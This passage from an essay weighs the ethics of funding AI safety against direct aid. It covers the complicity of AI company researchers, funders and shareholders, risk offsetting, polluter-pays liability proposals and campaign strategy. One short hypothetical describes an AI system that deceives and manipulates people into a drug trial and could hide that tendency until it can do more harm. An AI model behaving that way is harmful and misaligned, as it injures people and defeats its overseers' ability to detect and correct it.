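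Because the losses in this example are so unequal, it shows only that greater need sometimes outweighs a duty of repair. If Bill had broken Ann's leg and Carl had broken his own in a fall, Bill should probably help Ann first. Likewise, a donor who shares responsibility for deaths from poverty may have to prevent those deaths before a similar number of deaths from AI. If she could prevent far more deaths through AI safety work, her duty of repair might be outweighed, as Ann's claim is by Carl's in the original example.

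## Complicity of safety funders and researchers

A donor who has contributed to poverty or to AI risk is no longer a bystander to it. Many people who fund, staff or own AI companies became involved because they wanted the technology to be safe. If building it is wrong, they may be complicit, meaning they share the blame for a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Even a donor with no such ties has to consider this, because some safety research happens inside the companies, and the biggest funder of AI safety charities invested early in one of them.

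### Joining a wrong and contributing to it

Philosophers disagree about whether complicity depends on making a difference. Christopher Kutz, in his book *Complicity*, argues that it doesn't. He thinks a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes part in it. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many planes took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds every airman accountable, because each meant to do his part in the raid. Peter Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that people bear this responsibility in addition to any they have for harm they cause directly. He also asks whether it extends to an embedded reporter who is present at a killing.

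Kutz's principle leaves out people who knowingly help a group without caring about its aims. Lawson (2013) therefore extends it to anyone who knowingly takes part in a collective harm. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that someone can be complicit just by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if she doesn't take part in it or share the wrongdoers' purpose.

Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity comes in degrees. A contributor deserves more blame the worse the wrong is, the more responsible she is for her contribution, the more she contributes, and the more she shares the wrongdoer's aims. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on their book, her responsibility depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing, and knows that the act is wrong. The size of her contribution depends partly on whether the wrong could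 go ahead without it, how close it is to the wrong, whether she can reverse it, and whether she helped with the planning.

Lepora and Goodin also think that complicity, though wrong in itself, may be the right choice when it is the only way to achieve a greater good. So even if someone is complicit in AI development, it doesn't follow that she should have stayed away.

### Safety researchers inside a company

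Suppose prison guards torture inmates, and a doctor takes a job there to treat them. She relieves the inmates' pain and may save lives, but she also keeps them fit for further interrogation. A safety researcher at an AI company is in a similar position if AI development is wrong. She may make the company's models less likely to kill anyone. But customers want models that reliably follow instructions, so her work may also help the company sell its models and build the next ones sooner.

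On Kutz's view, it matters what she intends to take part in. If she wants the company to build advanced AI and sees safety as her share of the job, she has joined the project, however small her effect on it. She might answer that she only wants to protect people from something others are building, as the doctor is there only for the prisoners. But Pauer-Studer argues in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* that complicity can also come from a professional role that depends on an organisation's principles. An employee who decides whether a model is safe enough to release has to apply the company's view of acceptable risk, whatever her own motives.

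Some of Lepora and Goodin's criteria count against the researcher, who acts voluntarily, works close to the wrong and probably understands the danger better than most people. In her favour, she may not share the company's commercial aims. Her contribution is hardest to assess, because the same work can both make a dangerous project safer and help it advance.

In November 2025, Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He can't plead ignorance of the risk, since he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits in the post announcing his decision. He also wrote that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important role in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He joined even though he thinks no private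 company should be able to impose such a risk.

He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help. AI companies write documents that describe how their models should behave, and he expects the content of these documents to matter more as AI gains influence. He gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from models that disobey the documents, and that better documents would do little to prevent this disobedience. He also wanted to see firsthand the pressures on AI companies that he had been writing about from a distance.

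Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on his view that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. An employee of a harmful institution usually strengthens whatever it already does, which is a reason not to work there, but her own work can still do more good than harm. Carlsmith knows safety researchers at institutions he thinks are much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful overall, and he believes they are acting rightly. He recognises that good results don't settle whether a constraint forbids such work. He doesn't try to fully resolve that question, and relies on a reasonably strong intuition that the work is permissible for at least some of the people he knows.

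People who think AI development is a grave wrong may not share this intuition. Lepora and Goodin's view offers a more developed defence, but to use it Carlsmith would have to show that he couldn't do as much good without contributing to the company. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought he could do as much good elsewhere. The critic called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and suggested that he work for an international treaty instead, as a lobbyist, diplomat or public communicator. Another commenter replied that the two disagreed only about how strong the same arguments were. When the critic counted the votes, 16 readers had disagreed with the critic's comment and three had agreed, while six had disagreed with Carlsmith's post and three had agreed.

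Another reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in Anthropic, since he might one day have to call a model unsafe and lose money by doing so. He replied that the conflict of interest was real, but he planned to take the shares for now, partly to donate more and partly for his own security and his family. He also worries that his joining the company will lead people to trust it more than they should. If it does, lending the company his reputation further contributes to whatever it does wrong. He published his doubts partly to limit that effect.

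A different Anthropic employee, who works on making the models more capable, believes that this work reduces the risk of extinction on balance but sees about a 25% chance that it is a terrible mistake and immensely harmful. The employee also argued that most people at AI companies don't break a moral rule by taking their jobs, because they think the work is less harmful than critics do. Someone replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility, and that a person who unknowingly works for a scam company should still help the customers it robbed.

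An employee who has estimated the danger at one in four can't claim ignorance of it. Taking the job might still have the higher expected value, but on views that include a right against risk, good intentions don't justify that choice to the people who would be harmed if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Research that also improves products

A researcher at a university can contribute to AI development without joining a company. Suppose she finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. Her method makes them less likely to do something dangerous, but it also makes them more useful, and companies can spend the extra revenue on more powerful systems. This happened with the technique of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which safety researchers helped develop and OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

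On Kutz's view, the researcher is probably not complicit, since she doesn't intend to take part in any company's project. Lepora and Goodin could still hold her complicit if she knows how companies will use her method. Her contribution is distant from the final decision to release a model, but she can't withdraw the method once she has published it.

It also matters whether the companies would have found the method without her. "Someone else would have done it" is a poor excuse for committing a wrong, but on Lepora and Goodin's view it can reduce the blame for only contributing to one. Companies have good reason to look for methods that improve their products, so her discovery may have saved them only a few months.

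She could reduce her contribution further by choosing research with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous behaviour. But a system that people can control is usually a better product, so researchers who avoided everything profitable would neglect much of the safety problem. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about this, though he sees arguments on both sides.

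### Funders and shareholders

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. Much of its funding came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine 2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. He then helped get Anthropic started, because its founders had left OpenAI promising to put safety first. Another early backer was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds research on extinction risk.

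These funders shared the companies' stated aim of making AI safe but not the aim of winning a race, which counts in their favour on Lepora and Goodin's view. Giving money early counts against them, because a new company has few other backers and may not survive without them. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board also gave Open Philanthropy a part in the company's planning. On Kutz's view, someone who pays a careful company to build advanced AI has joined the project, because they still intend the company to build it.

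The funders also knew less than an investor knows today. In 2017, few people could have predicted how soon AI would become dangerous or how OpenAI would change. Carlsmith reports some evidence that early investors in Anthropic thought it had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic now pushes that frontier, but if it gave those investors that impression, they are less responsible for what it did with their money.

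According to Jacobine's excerpt, Moskovitz said in November 2026 that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every company at the frontier should slow down. The couple had transferred their stake to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it. The transfer removed their personal gain but could not undo the contribution they had made by investing in Anthropic. Speaking out against the race may do more than the transfer to limit the damage.

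Anthropic went public that same month. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Investors in these sales gave the company money it can use to develop AI. Anyone who bought a share on the market the next day paid its previous owner instead. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO*, such trades don't change how much the company raised.

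A donor who bought $10,000 of Anthropic shares from another investor has contributed almost nothing to the company. Her purchase might raise the share price very slightly, which would help the company if it sold more shares later. Selling the shares to someone else would make just as little difference. Slim's review, *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, describes people who accept a wrong without openly contributing to it, and she may be in that category. But she profits if the company gets ahead, which could make her slower to support a law that would hold it back.

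The listing has also spread this conflict of interest to charities. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares. Together they have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which is worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

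A safety charity that expects such gifts will have less to spend if Anthropic slows down and its share price falls. Accepting the money doesn't in itself make the charity complicit, since it gives the company nothing in return, but the charity does help the company if it softens its criticism to please its donors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it, so some of these charities may soon have to choose between keeping their funding and expressing their views.

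### Whether safety work can offset a contribution

Suppose an investor's money has sped up AI development, and she donates to safety research to make up for it. Philosophers have discussed a similar case, in which people fly and then pay for trees to be planted. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, compare people who go out on a river above a town. Peg rows, while Meg takes a motorboat that discharges a toxin but also runs a machine that extracts the same amount. Meg's trip may change who falls ill, just as shaking a bag of lottery balls may change which one comes out. But it doesn't make anyone more likely to fall ill, so she imposes no risk. Greg also takes a motorboat, but he runs his extractor in a different river. He protects another town while endangering this one, and it is hard to see how he could justify that to the people he endangers.

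The investor's position is better than Greg's in one way. Extinction would kill everyone, so her investment endangers the same people that safety research protects. If the investment raises everyone's chance of dying by one in a hundred million and her donation to safety research lowers it by the same amount, nobody's prospects are worse.

However, Barry and Cullity don't accept every reduction in risk as an offset. Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains two of their restrictions. If the town has already paid a boater to extract toxin from the river, he can't use that extraction to offset his own trip, because he owes it anyway. He also can't pay his neighbour Ned to stay at home and then pollute the river in Ned's place. Both restrictions are a problem for the investor. If she pays to make her own company's models safer, she may only be funding precautions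 that the company already owes to the people it endangers. If she pays to make a rival's models safer, she is reducing a risk that somebody else would have imposed, which is like paying Ned to stay at home.

Berkey thinks the rule about Ned is too strict. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. The boater can spend $100 to extract 100 units, but Ned will still go out, and the river will contain 1,100. He can instead pay Ned $50 to stay at home and spend the other $50 extracting 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The rule permits only the first option, which is hard to defend because that option is more dangerous. Berkey proposes that the boater must spend at least what it would cost to extract all his own toxin, and must choose the combination of methods that reduces risk most. If no extractor exists, he may not go boating, because he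 would be using Ned's wrongdoing to excuse his own.

The closest thing to an extractor for AI risk may be a defence that works against any company's systems, such as repairing the software flaws that a rogue AI could exploit. But nobody knows how much of this work would cancel out a given investment. Unless the investor can make at least a rough estimate, she can't use Berkey's rule to justify what she did.

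An offset also has to arrive in time. Barry and Cullity accept that trees absorb carbon some time after a flight releases it, leaving people in slightly more danger in the meantime. They consider this delay minor because carbon stays in the atmosphere for over a thousand years. If a lifetime of emissions would take a total of six months of life from other people, offsetting them a year late would reduce the loss to about four hours. AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, so safety research that comes a year late might offset nothing.

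John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, doubt that leaving each person's prospects unchanged is enough. In one of their cases, a mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which lowers each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still acts wrongly. Barry and Cullity claim only that an offset can remove the objection about risk, not that it removes every moral objection. But the mercenary's victims would surely object to the risk too.

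John and colleagues also argue that if people can make up for one wrong by preventing similar harm to others, it is hard to avoid excusing every wrong. Suppose a donation can make up for some minor harm. A slightly larger donation should then make up for a slightly worse harm, and so on, until an arsonist can burn a family of six to death and make up for it by paying for fire safety elsewhere. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to draw a sharp line between two almost equally serious wrongs or reject such offsets altogether. The argument concerns donations that help people other than the victims, so it applies less directly to the investor, whose donation protects the people she endangered.

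The university researcher may not need an offset. If her method speeds up development and makes it safer, and everyone's risk of dying from AI falls on balance, she has made nobody's prospects worse.

### Whether direct aid avoids the problem

A donor with no ties to AI companies can avoid complicity by buying nets, which contribute nothing to AI development. She can also avoid all or nearly all of it by funding safety research of little use to the companies. Complicity therefore gives her a reason to choose carefully among safety projects, but only a weak reason to prefer nets to all of them.

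Direct aid works less well for an investor who has already added to the danger. Suppose her investment raised the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, or 80 expected deaths, and she then spends $1 million on nets, saving about 180 people. A child who sleeps under a net is better off overall, but billions of other people still face the extra risk and get nothing in return. Barry and Cullity say that someone who imposes a serious risk generally can't justify it by using the money that could have removed it to do more good for others. If the investor can still reduce the risk she added, she has a special reason to do so before buying nets, even if nets would save more lives per dollar. A large enough difference in need could outweigh this reason, as with Bill and the broken window.

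John and colleagues give another reason for the investor to fund work on AI risk. They think people responsible for a particular kind of harm should show that they oppose it, because this encourages others to take the harm seriously. If she gives only to malaria charities, she does little to show that she objects to the AI race she helped pay for.

The same problem arises on a much larger scale for people who made their fortunes by building AI. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth is a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. If charities could keep saving lives for $5,500 each, the $112 billion that Anthropic's founders have promised would save about 20 million people. Raising the chance of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would cause about as many expected deaths among people alive today. If the founders have wrongly imposed a risk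 of that size, giving to the poor does not make imposing it permissible, though keeping the money would be worse still.

Charities don't contribute to AI development by accepting this money, and turning it down would leave poor families worse off without making anyone safer. But a charity that keeps donated AI shares in the hope of a higher price has a financial interest in the companies' success. The Against Malaria Foundation could avoid this by immediately selling any AI shares it receives from Coefficient Giving and spending the money on nets.

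## Whether AI developers should pay for AI safety

If a factory leaks chemicals into a river, its owner should pay for the clean-up. Similarly, it seems that AI developers who wrongfully endanger everyone should pay for the research and safeguards that would reduce the danger. This may give a donor a reason to leave AI safety to them and buy bed nets instead, since no one is similarly liable for malaria. If developers don't pay what they owe, though, it isn't obvious what she should do.

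### Who should bear the cost

Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a harm or risk should bear the cost of dealing with it. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, this is one of three principles on which climate ethicists have largely converged. The other two are that those who benefited from the polluting activity should pay, and that the wealthy should pay in proportion to their wealth.

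Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, defends the polluter-pays principle but thinks it needs a supplement. One worry is that nobody can say how much harm each polluter causes. For example, scientists expected the sea around Bangladesh to rise by almost two metres by 2100, with only 70 centimetres due to human-caused climate change. It is very hard to work out how much damage those 70 centimetres alone would do. Caney replies that this makes the principle difficult to apply but not unfair.

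The harm from AI may never happen, so developers can't pay in proportion to the damage. They could pay in proportion to the risk they add, or to a rough proxy for it, such as the computing power they use to train their largest models. They would also have to pay early, because an AI catastrophe could kill the developers, the victims and everyone else who might have paid. With climate change, many of the people who burned coal in the nineteenth century died before anyone could bill them, but their descendants and other wealthy people can still pay for sea walls.

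Another worry is that some polluters didn't know they were doing harm. Caney cites Henry Shue, among others, for the view that they should pay anyway, but finds this too harsh. If stepping on a certain spot injured people on the other side of the world, and nobody could have known this, it would seem unfair to charge the person who stepped there unless they gained by it. Caney therefore proposes that excusably ignorant polluters should pay no more than they benefited.

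This limit could protect someone who did early AI research without suspecting any danger, but it doesn't protect today's leading developers. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They can't claim ignorance, so they may owe more than they have earned.

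Under the beneficiary-pays principle, shareholders (including funders who hold AI shares) and customers would also have to pay. A patient whose life was saved by a drug that AI helped discover would have to pay too, which seems harsh. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* argues that people who benefit from a harm they didn't cause have no duty to compensate the victims, in climate policy or anywhere else. Shareholders in AI companies are less innocent than the patient if they invested knowing the danger.

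Under the ability-to-pay principle, shareholders would pay too. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends a proposed tax on AI companies' stock partly because shareholders can best afford it. But the principle also applies to a rich donor who has never owned an AI share. She might object that the danger isn't her fault. Caney answers a similar objection about climate change by pointing out that if the wealthy don't pay, the cost will fall on the poor or the victims, who aren't at fault either. This is also a reason for her to buy nets, so it doesn't settle which cause she should choose.

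Caney uses ability to pay to decide who should bear the costs of what he calls the Remainder, which is harm from the emissions of earlier generations, natural climate change, and emissions that poor people need for a decent life. The Remainder doesn't include harm caused by living, rich polluters who refuse to pay, and the donor may face a similar refusal from AI developers.

### When the man who pushed the child refuses to help

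Suppose the man who pushed a child into the pond stays on the bank and could easily pull the child out, but refuses. Bauhn (2011) says in *The Extension and Limits of the Duty to Rescue* that the man has the first duty to act because he caused the danger. Once he refuses, a passer-by who can save the child at little cost must do so, and the child has a right to her help. The man is then to blame both for endangering the child and for leaving the rescue to the passer-by.

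Liam Murphy disagrees with the general principle behind this verdict. He thinks people are required to do only their fair share of helping others, meaning what they would have to do if everyone else did theirs. If the man did his share, the passer-by would have nothing to do, so on a strict reading of this view she may walk on. Murphy thinks conscientious people shouldn't have to make sacrifices because others behave badly. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the child shouldn't suffer for other people's failings either, and has far more to lose.

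David Miller takes a less extreme position in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*. In his example, a swimmer is in trouble, and the lifeguard says he will deal with it after finishing his beer and sandwich. Miller thinks a bystander who can swim may have a duty to go in, but only a duty of humanity. The lifeguard has a duty of justice, which others may force him to perform, and his failure doesn't transfer that duty to the bystander. If she does nothing, she is at fault, but only the lifeguard has wronged the swimmer. If she suffers a loss in the rescue, she can demand that he compensate her. By the same reasoning, a donor who funds safety work that developers should have funded may have a claim against them.

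In *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, Stemplowska (2019) defends a stronger duty to take up the slack. She imagines ten adults beside a lake in which ten children are drowning. One adult saves all ten at no noticeable cost. If everyone's duty stayed fixed at saving one child, the other nine adults would each still have to save one, though no child needs saving. Stemplowska concludes that duties depend on what remains to be done, so they can grow when others do too little, just as they shrink when others do more. She thinks people may refuse to relieve someone's dire need only if the burden would be unreasonable, and that unfairness between rescuers doesn't make a bearable burden unreasonable. Unlike Miller, she holds that others may enforce this duty.

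Anya Karnein also thinks people must take up the slack when others don't do their share. She suggests that the unfairness of this should count against those who didn't help, for instance when deciding what compensation they owe, and shouldn't reduce the duty of those who did. Finley (2023) endorses this suggestion in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, and adds that people who shirk a rescue wrong both the victims and the rescuers who have to do more.

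He applies this to a case that resembles an industry with several developers. Six children are drowning, and three adults can each save two easily and three at most. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the third adult saves three. Smith says his inaction made no difference to her, because if he had helped and Jones hadn't, he and she would have saved three each. Jones can say the same. Finley answers that each man's inaction still contributed to her burden, as each vote for a winning candidate contributes to the victory even if the candidate would have won without it. An AI company likewise can't excuse its failure to pay by saying that, because its rivals weren't paying either, donors would have had to give just as much even if it had paid.

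The case for taking up the slack is persuasive when the passer-by has only one child to save. The donor is choosing between two causes, so she is more like a passer-by who can save either the pushed child, with the man still standing there, or a child who slipped into another pond. Miller's view might favour the child who slipped, because nobody else has a duty of justice to save that child.

Even if AI developers should pay for AI safety, that probably doesn't strengthen the case for direct aid. Miller limits the strict duty of rescue to people who are physically close, so the donor doesn't have it towards a family in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Others also have a duty to help that family and aren't meeting it. Its government owes it basic health care, and richer governments can easily afford more aid than they give, as the American cuts of 2025 showed. A donor who buys bed nets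 is paying for what these governments should provide. If she should refuse to pay for what others owe, she has a reason to refuse both causes.

How the man will react matters more. If he would jump in as soon as the passer-by left, she should run to the other pond, and both children would live. If he would let the child drown, his guilt gives her no reason to leave that child rather than the other. The donor therefore needs to predict what developers and governments will do if she doesn't pay.

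### What a gift buys when others spend less

Economists say that a gift crowds out other spending when it leads someone else to spend less. Suppose a donor gives $10 million for AI safety, and a company responds by cutting its safety budget by $6 million. The gift adds only $4 million of safety work, so each additional dollar of safety work costs the donor $2.50. If the company spends the $6 million building more powerful models, the gift may do even less good, or do harm.

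GiveWell's estimates for nets already account for other funders' reactions, so a fair comparison must do the same for AI safety. On the earlier estimates, $1 million of safety work saves 4,000 living people in expectation if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. If 60% of the gift only replaces money that others would have spent, that falls to 1,600, still far more than the 182 that nets would save. That share would have to exceed 95% to reverse the ranking. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, nets save more living people even before the adjustment, which lowers the figure for safety work from 80 to 32.

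Whether companies would cut back this much probably depends on what the donor funds. A company needs to test its own models before it sells them, so a grant for those tests may well replace money the company would have spent. It has less reason to pay for basic safety research that its rivals can use for free. Weil expects developers to underinvest in such research even if they have to pay for the harm their systems cause, and thinks governments and philanthropists should help fill the gap. These predictions are based on companies' incentives, not on measurements of how they respond to gifts. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people are more tempted to hold back if they know others will cover for them, but Finley leaves that psychological question open.

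Funding totals show how much the field has changed, though they can't answer the question either. Manifund, which makes AI safety grants itself, estimates how much the field's main funders give. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. According to the notes in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, some of these figures are extrapolated from part of a year or from a funder's announced plans. The notes also give no total for non-public grants, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

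Philanthropic giving and money from a company's own foundation have risen together, possibly because donors and the company are both responding to more capable AI. Grants are also only part of the spending on AI safety, because companies pay their own safety teams and some governments run institutes that test models. A better test of crowding out would compare a company's budget for a particular kind of safety work before and after outside funders began paying for it.

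The growth in grants matters even if there is no crowding out, because Greaves and MacAskill's estimates depend on the field being neglected. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a single grant of $160 million, the largest that Coefficient Giving had made for AI safety. With this much money available, somebody else might well have funded the donor's project if the donor had not.

### Making developers pay

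The donor's dilemma would be less serious if the law made developers pay. Weil explains that people harmed by AI now usually have to show negligence, which courts interpret narrowly. If a driver hits someone with a large car, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. Likewise, a developer that follows standard precautions is unlikely to be liable, even if those precautions are inadequate and releasing the model was reckless.

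Weil wants courts to apply strict liability, which already makes people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers pay for the harm their activity causes, even if they were careful. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law of this kind for companies that train the largest general-purpose models. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective.

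OpenAI has supported a bill that would do nearly the opposite. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from civil liability for catastrophic harm, including cases with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. A company that supports such a law is trying to make others bear the cost if its precautions fail.

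Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. If an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt it, it has no greater financial reason to prevent one that would kill ten million. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. This would give each company a reason to care how its rivals behave, but nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

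Weil's solution is to charge companies for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is limited, but it reveals that the system deceives people in ways its makers didn't intend, and a more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked.

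Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that if 1,000 of them occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as costly as the largest harm a company can insure. If that limit is $100 billion, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover $100 trillion, but ten would cover only $1 trillion. Valuing eight billion lives at $1 million each puts the cost of extinction at $8 quadrillion, which would take 80,000 near misses to cover. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that get them sued without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says that damages should depend heavily on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one.

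Compulsory insurance would make companies pay before any harm occurs. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Premiums would make dangerous models more expensive to build, though insurers would struggle, like everyone else, to estimate the risk. Weil's earlier paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also considers putting part of any punitive damages into an AI safety fund, so that developers would pay for the research that donors now support.

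A tax on AI would raise money before any accident happens. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that such taxes could discourage harmful activity, compensate people harmed by AI and fund government oversight. Governments already know how to collect taxes, and the US Congress can pass them with a simple majority. But companies might move their computing abroad, and a badly designed tax could fall on the wrong firms. The revenue also doesn't necessarily go to safety. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal, for instance, would use a one-time tax on large AI companies' stock to start a public wealth fund.

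Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests requiring developers to hold permits for their computing power, with the number depending on the risk. Money from auctioning the permits could help emerging economies audit AI systems. This is close to a polluter-pays rule for risk, because developers would pay before any harm occurs. Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, would encourage safety research with tax credits and penalise companies that don't comply. The credits might produce more research, but taxpayers would cover part of a cost that the polluter-pays principle assigns to developers.

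Governments could also require each developer to spend a minimum amount on safety. This would limit crowding out, because a company already at the minimum couldn't cut its safety budget when donors funded safety work. But companies might relabel ordinary product testing as safety work, so regulators would have to check how they spent the money.

Instead of funding safety work directly, a donor could fund campaigns for such laws, like the bystander who makes the lifeguard do the rescue. If $1 million raised the chance of a $1 billion levy for safety research by one percentage point, it would produce an expected $10 million of research at the developers' expense.

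## What follows for strategy if AI development is wrongful

A levy would make AI developers pay to reduce the danger they create, but let them go on creating it. If building the most capable AI is like playing Russian roulette with everyone on earth, that seems too lenient. When a man aims a revolver at someone asleep, people tell him to put it down rather than asking him to pay to reduce the risk. A donor who takes the comparison seriously may want to fund campaigns to halt AI development, and may doubt whether she should fund campaigns for anything less.

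### A halt or something less

Besides campaigns for a halt, she could fund technical safety research, campaigns for regulation, or training for people who want to work on safety inside AI companies. Someone who only wants to reduce the risk will see these options differently from someone who also wants to stop a wrong.

| Option | If the aim is only to reduce risk | If the aim is also to stop a wrong |
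|---|---|---|
| Campaigning for a halt | Best if success is likely enough | The natural demand, since only a halt ends the gamble |
| Regulation | A smaller gain with better odds | Welcome, but not enough while the remaining risk is unjustified |
| Technical safety research | Good unless it speeds up development | Protects the victims but lets the gamble continue |
| Work inside companies | Good if the employee removes more risk than she adds | Suspect, because she may be taking part in the wrong |

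Someone who only wants to reduce risk compares the options by their expected effect. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a group of large funders can pay for one of two campaigns. A campaign for a global halt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, which would cut the risk to 2%. A campaign for strict safety rules has a one-in-a-hundred chance of succeeding, which would cut the risk to 7%. The halt campaign then lowers the risk by 0.008 percentage points in expectation and the safety rules campaign by 0.03, almost four times as much. The halt campaign would lower the expected risk more only if its chance of success were above 3.75 in a thousand.

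A 7% chance of killing everyone is still far too high to impose on people who haven't agreed to it. That is a good reason for developers to stop, but it doesn't show that funders should back the halt campaign. Suppose a passer-by finds a man about to fire a revolver at someone asleep, with bullets in three of its six chambers. She can't take the gun away, but she can talk him into removing two bullets, which would reduce the sleeper's chance of dying from 50% to about 17%. She should do it, and she can still insist that he has no right to fire. Likewise, funders can support safety rules without conceding that developers who follow them have a right to continue.

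Removing bullets can backfire if the man then decides that the game is safe enough to play four rounds instead of one. If he spins the cylinder each time, the sleeper's chance of dying rises to about 52%. Technical safety research could have a similar effect if it led companies to release more powerful systems sooner. Funders should worry about this whether or not they think development is wrong.

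If wrongness makes the reason to prevent a death only a few percent stronger, as the example of the arm and the finger suggested, it will rarely change which campaign is best. Wrongness matters more to what campaigners may demand. A regulator who only weighs costs and benefits counts a company's lost profits as a cost of any new rule. But if the company has no right to impose the risk, it has little claim to profits that depend on it. Patients who would wait longer for new medicines under the rule still have a complaint, since they have done nothing wrong.

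The two views also differ about when a campaign has achieved enough. Someone who only wants to reduce risk can stop once the money would do more good elsewhere. Someone who wants to stop a wrong should keep objecting until developers can justify the remaining risk to the people who bear it, even if she stops funding the campaign.

### Whether a careful company deserves support

Because constraints bind each company separately, a company that imposes a 5% risk can't excuse itself by pointing to a rival that imposes 20%. Someone who only wants to reduce risk may still support the careful company. If its research and lobbying cut the rival's risk from 20% to 10%, and the two risks are independent, everyone's chance of dying falls from 20% to 14.5%, even counting the 5% the careful company adds.

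Defenders of such a company might compare it to a country with nuclear weapons, but the comparison helps only a company that makes its rivals less dangerous. Many people think a country needn't give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, even though keeping them risks a war that kills millions. However, a country keeps these weapons mainly to deter an attack, and a company doesn't deter its rivals by building a powerful model and may even spur them on.

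Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, leaves some room for this defence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is acceptable for a developer to build a technology that threatens everyone because they would do it more safely than their competitors. But he is confident that any developer who does so must also do everything they can to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to build it.

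By that standard, what a careful company tells governments and the public matters, and so does how it builds its models. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic has said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier AI development. Its critics say its conduct hasn't matched this.

### The statement against Anthropic

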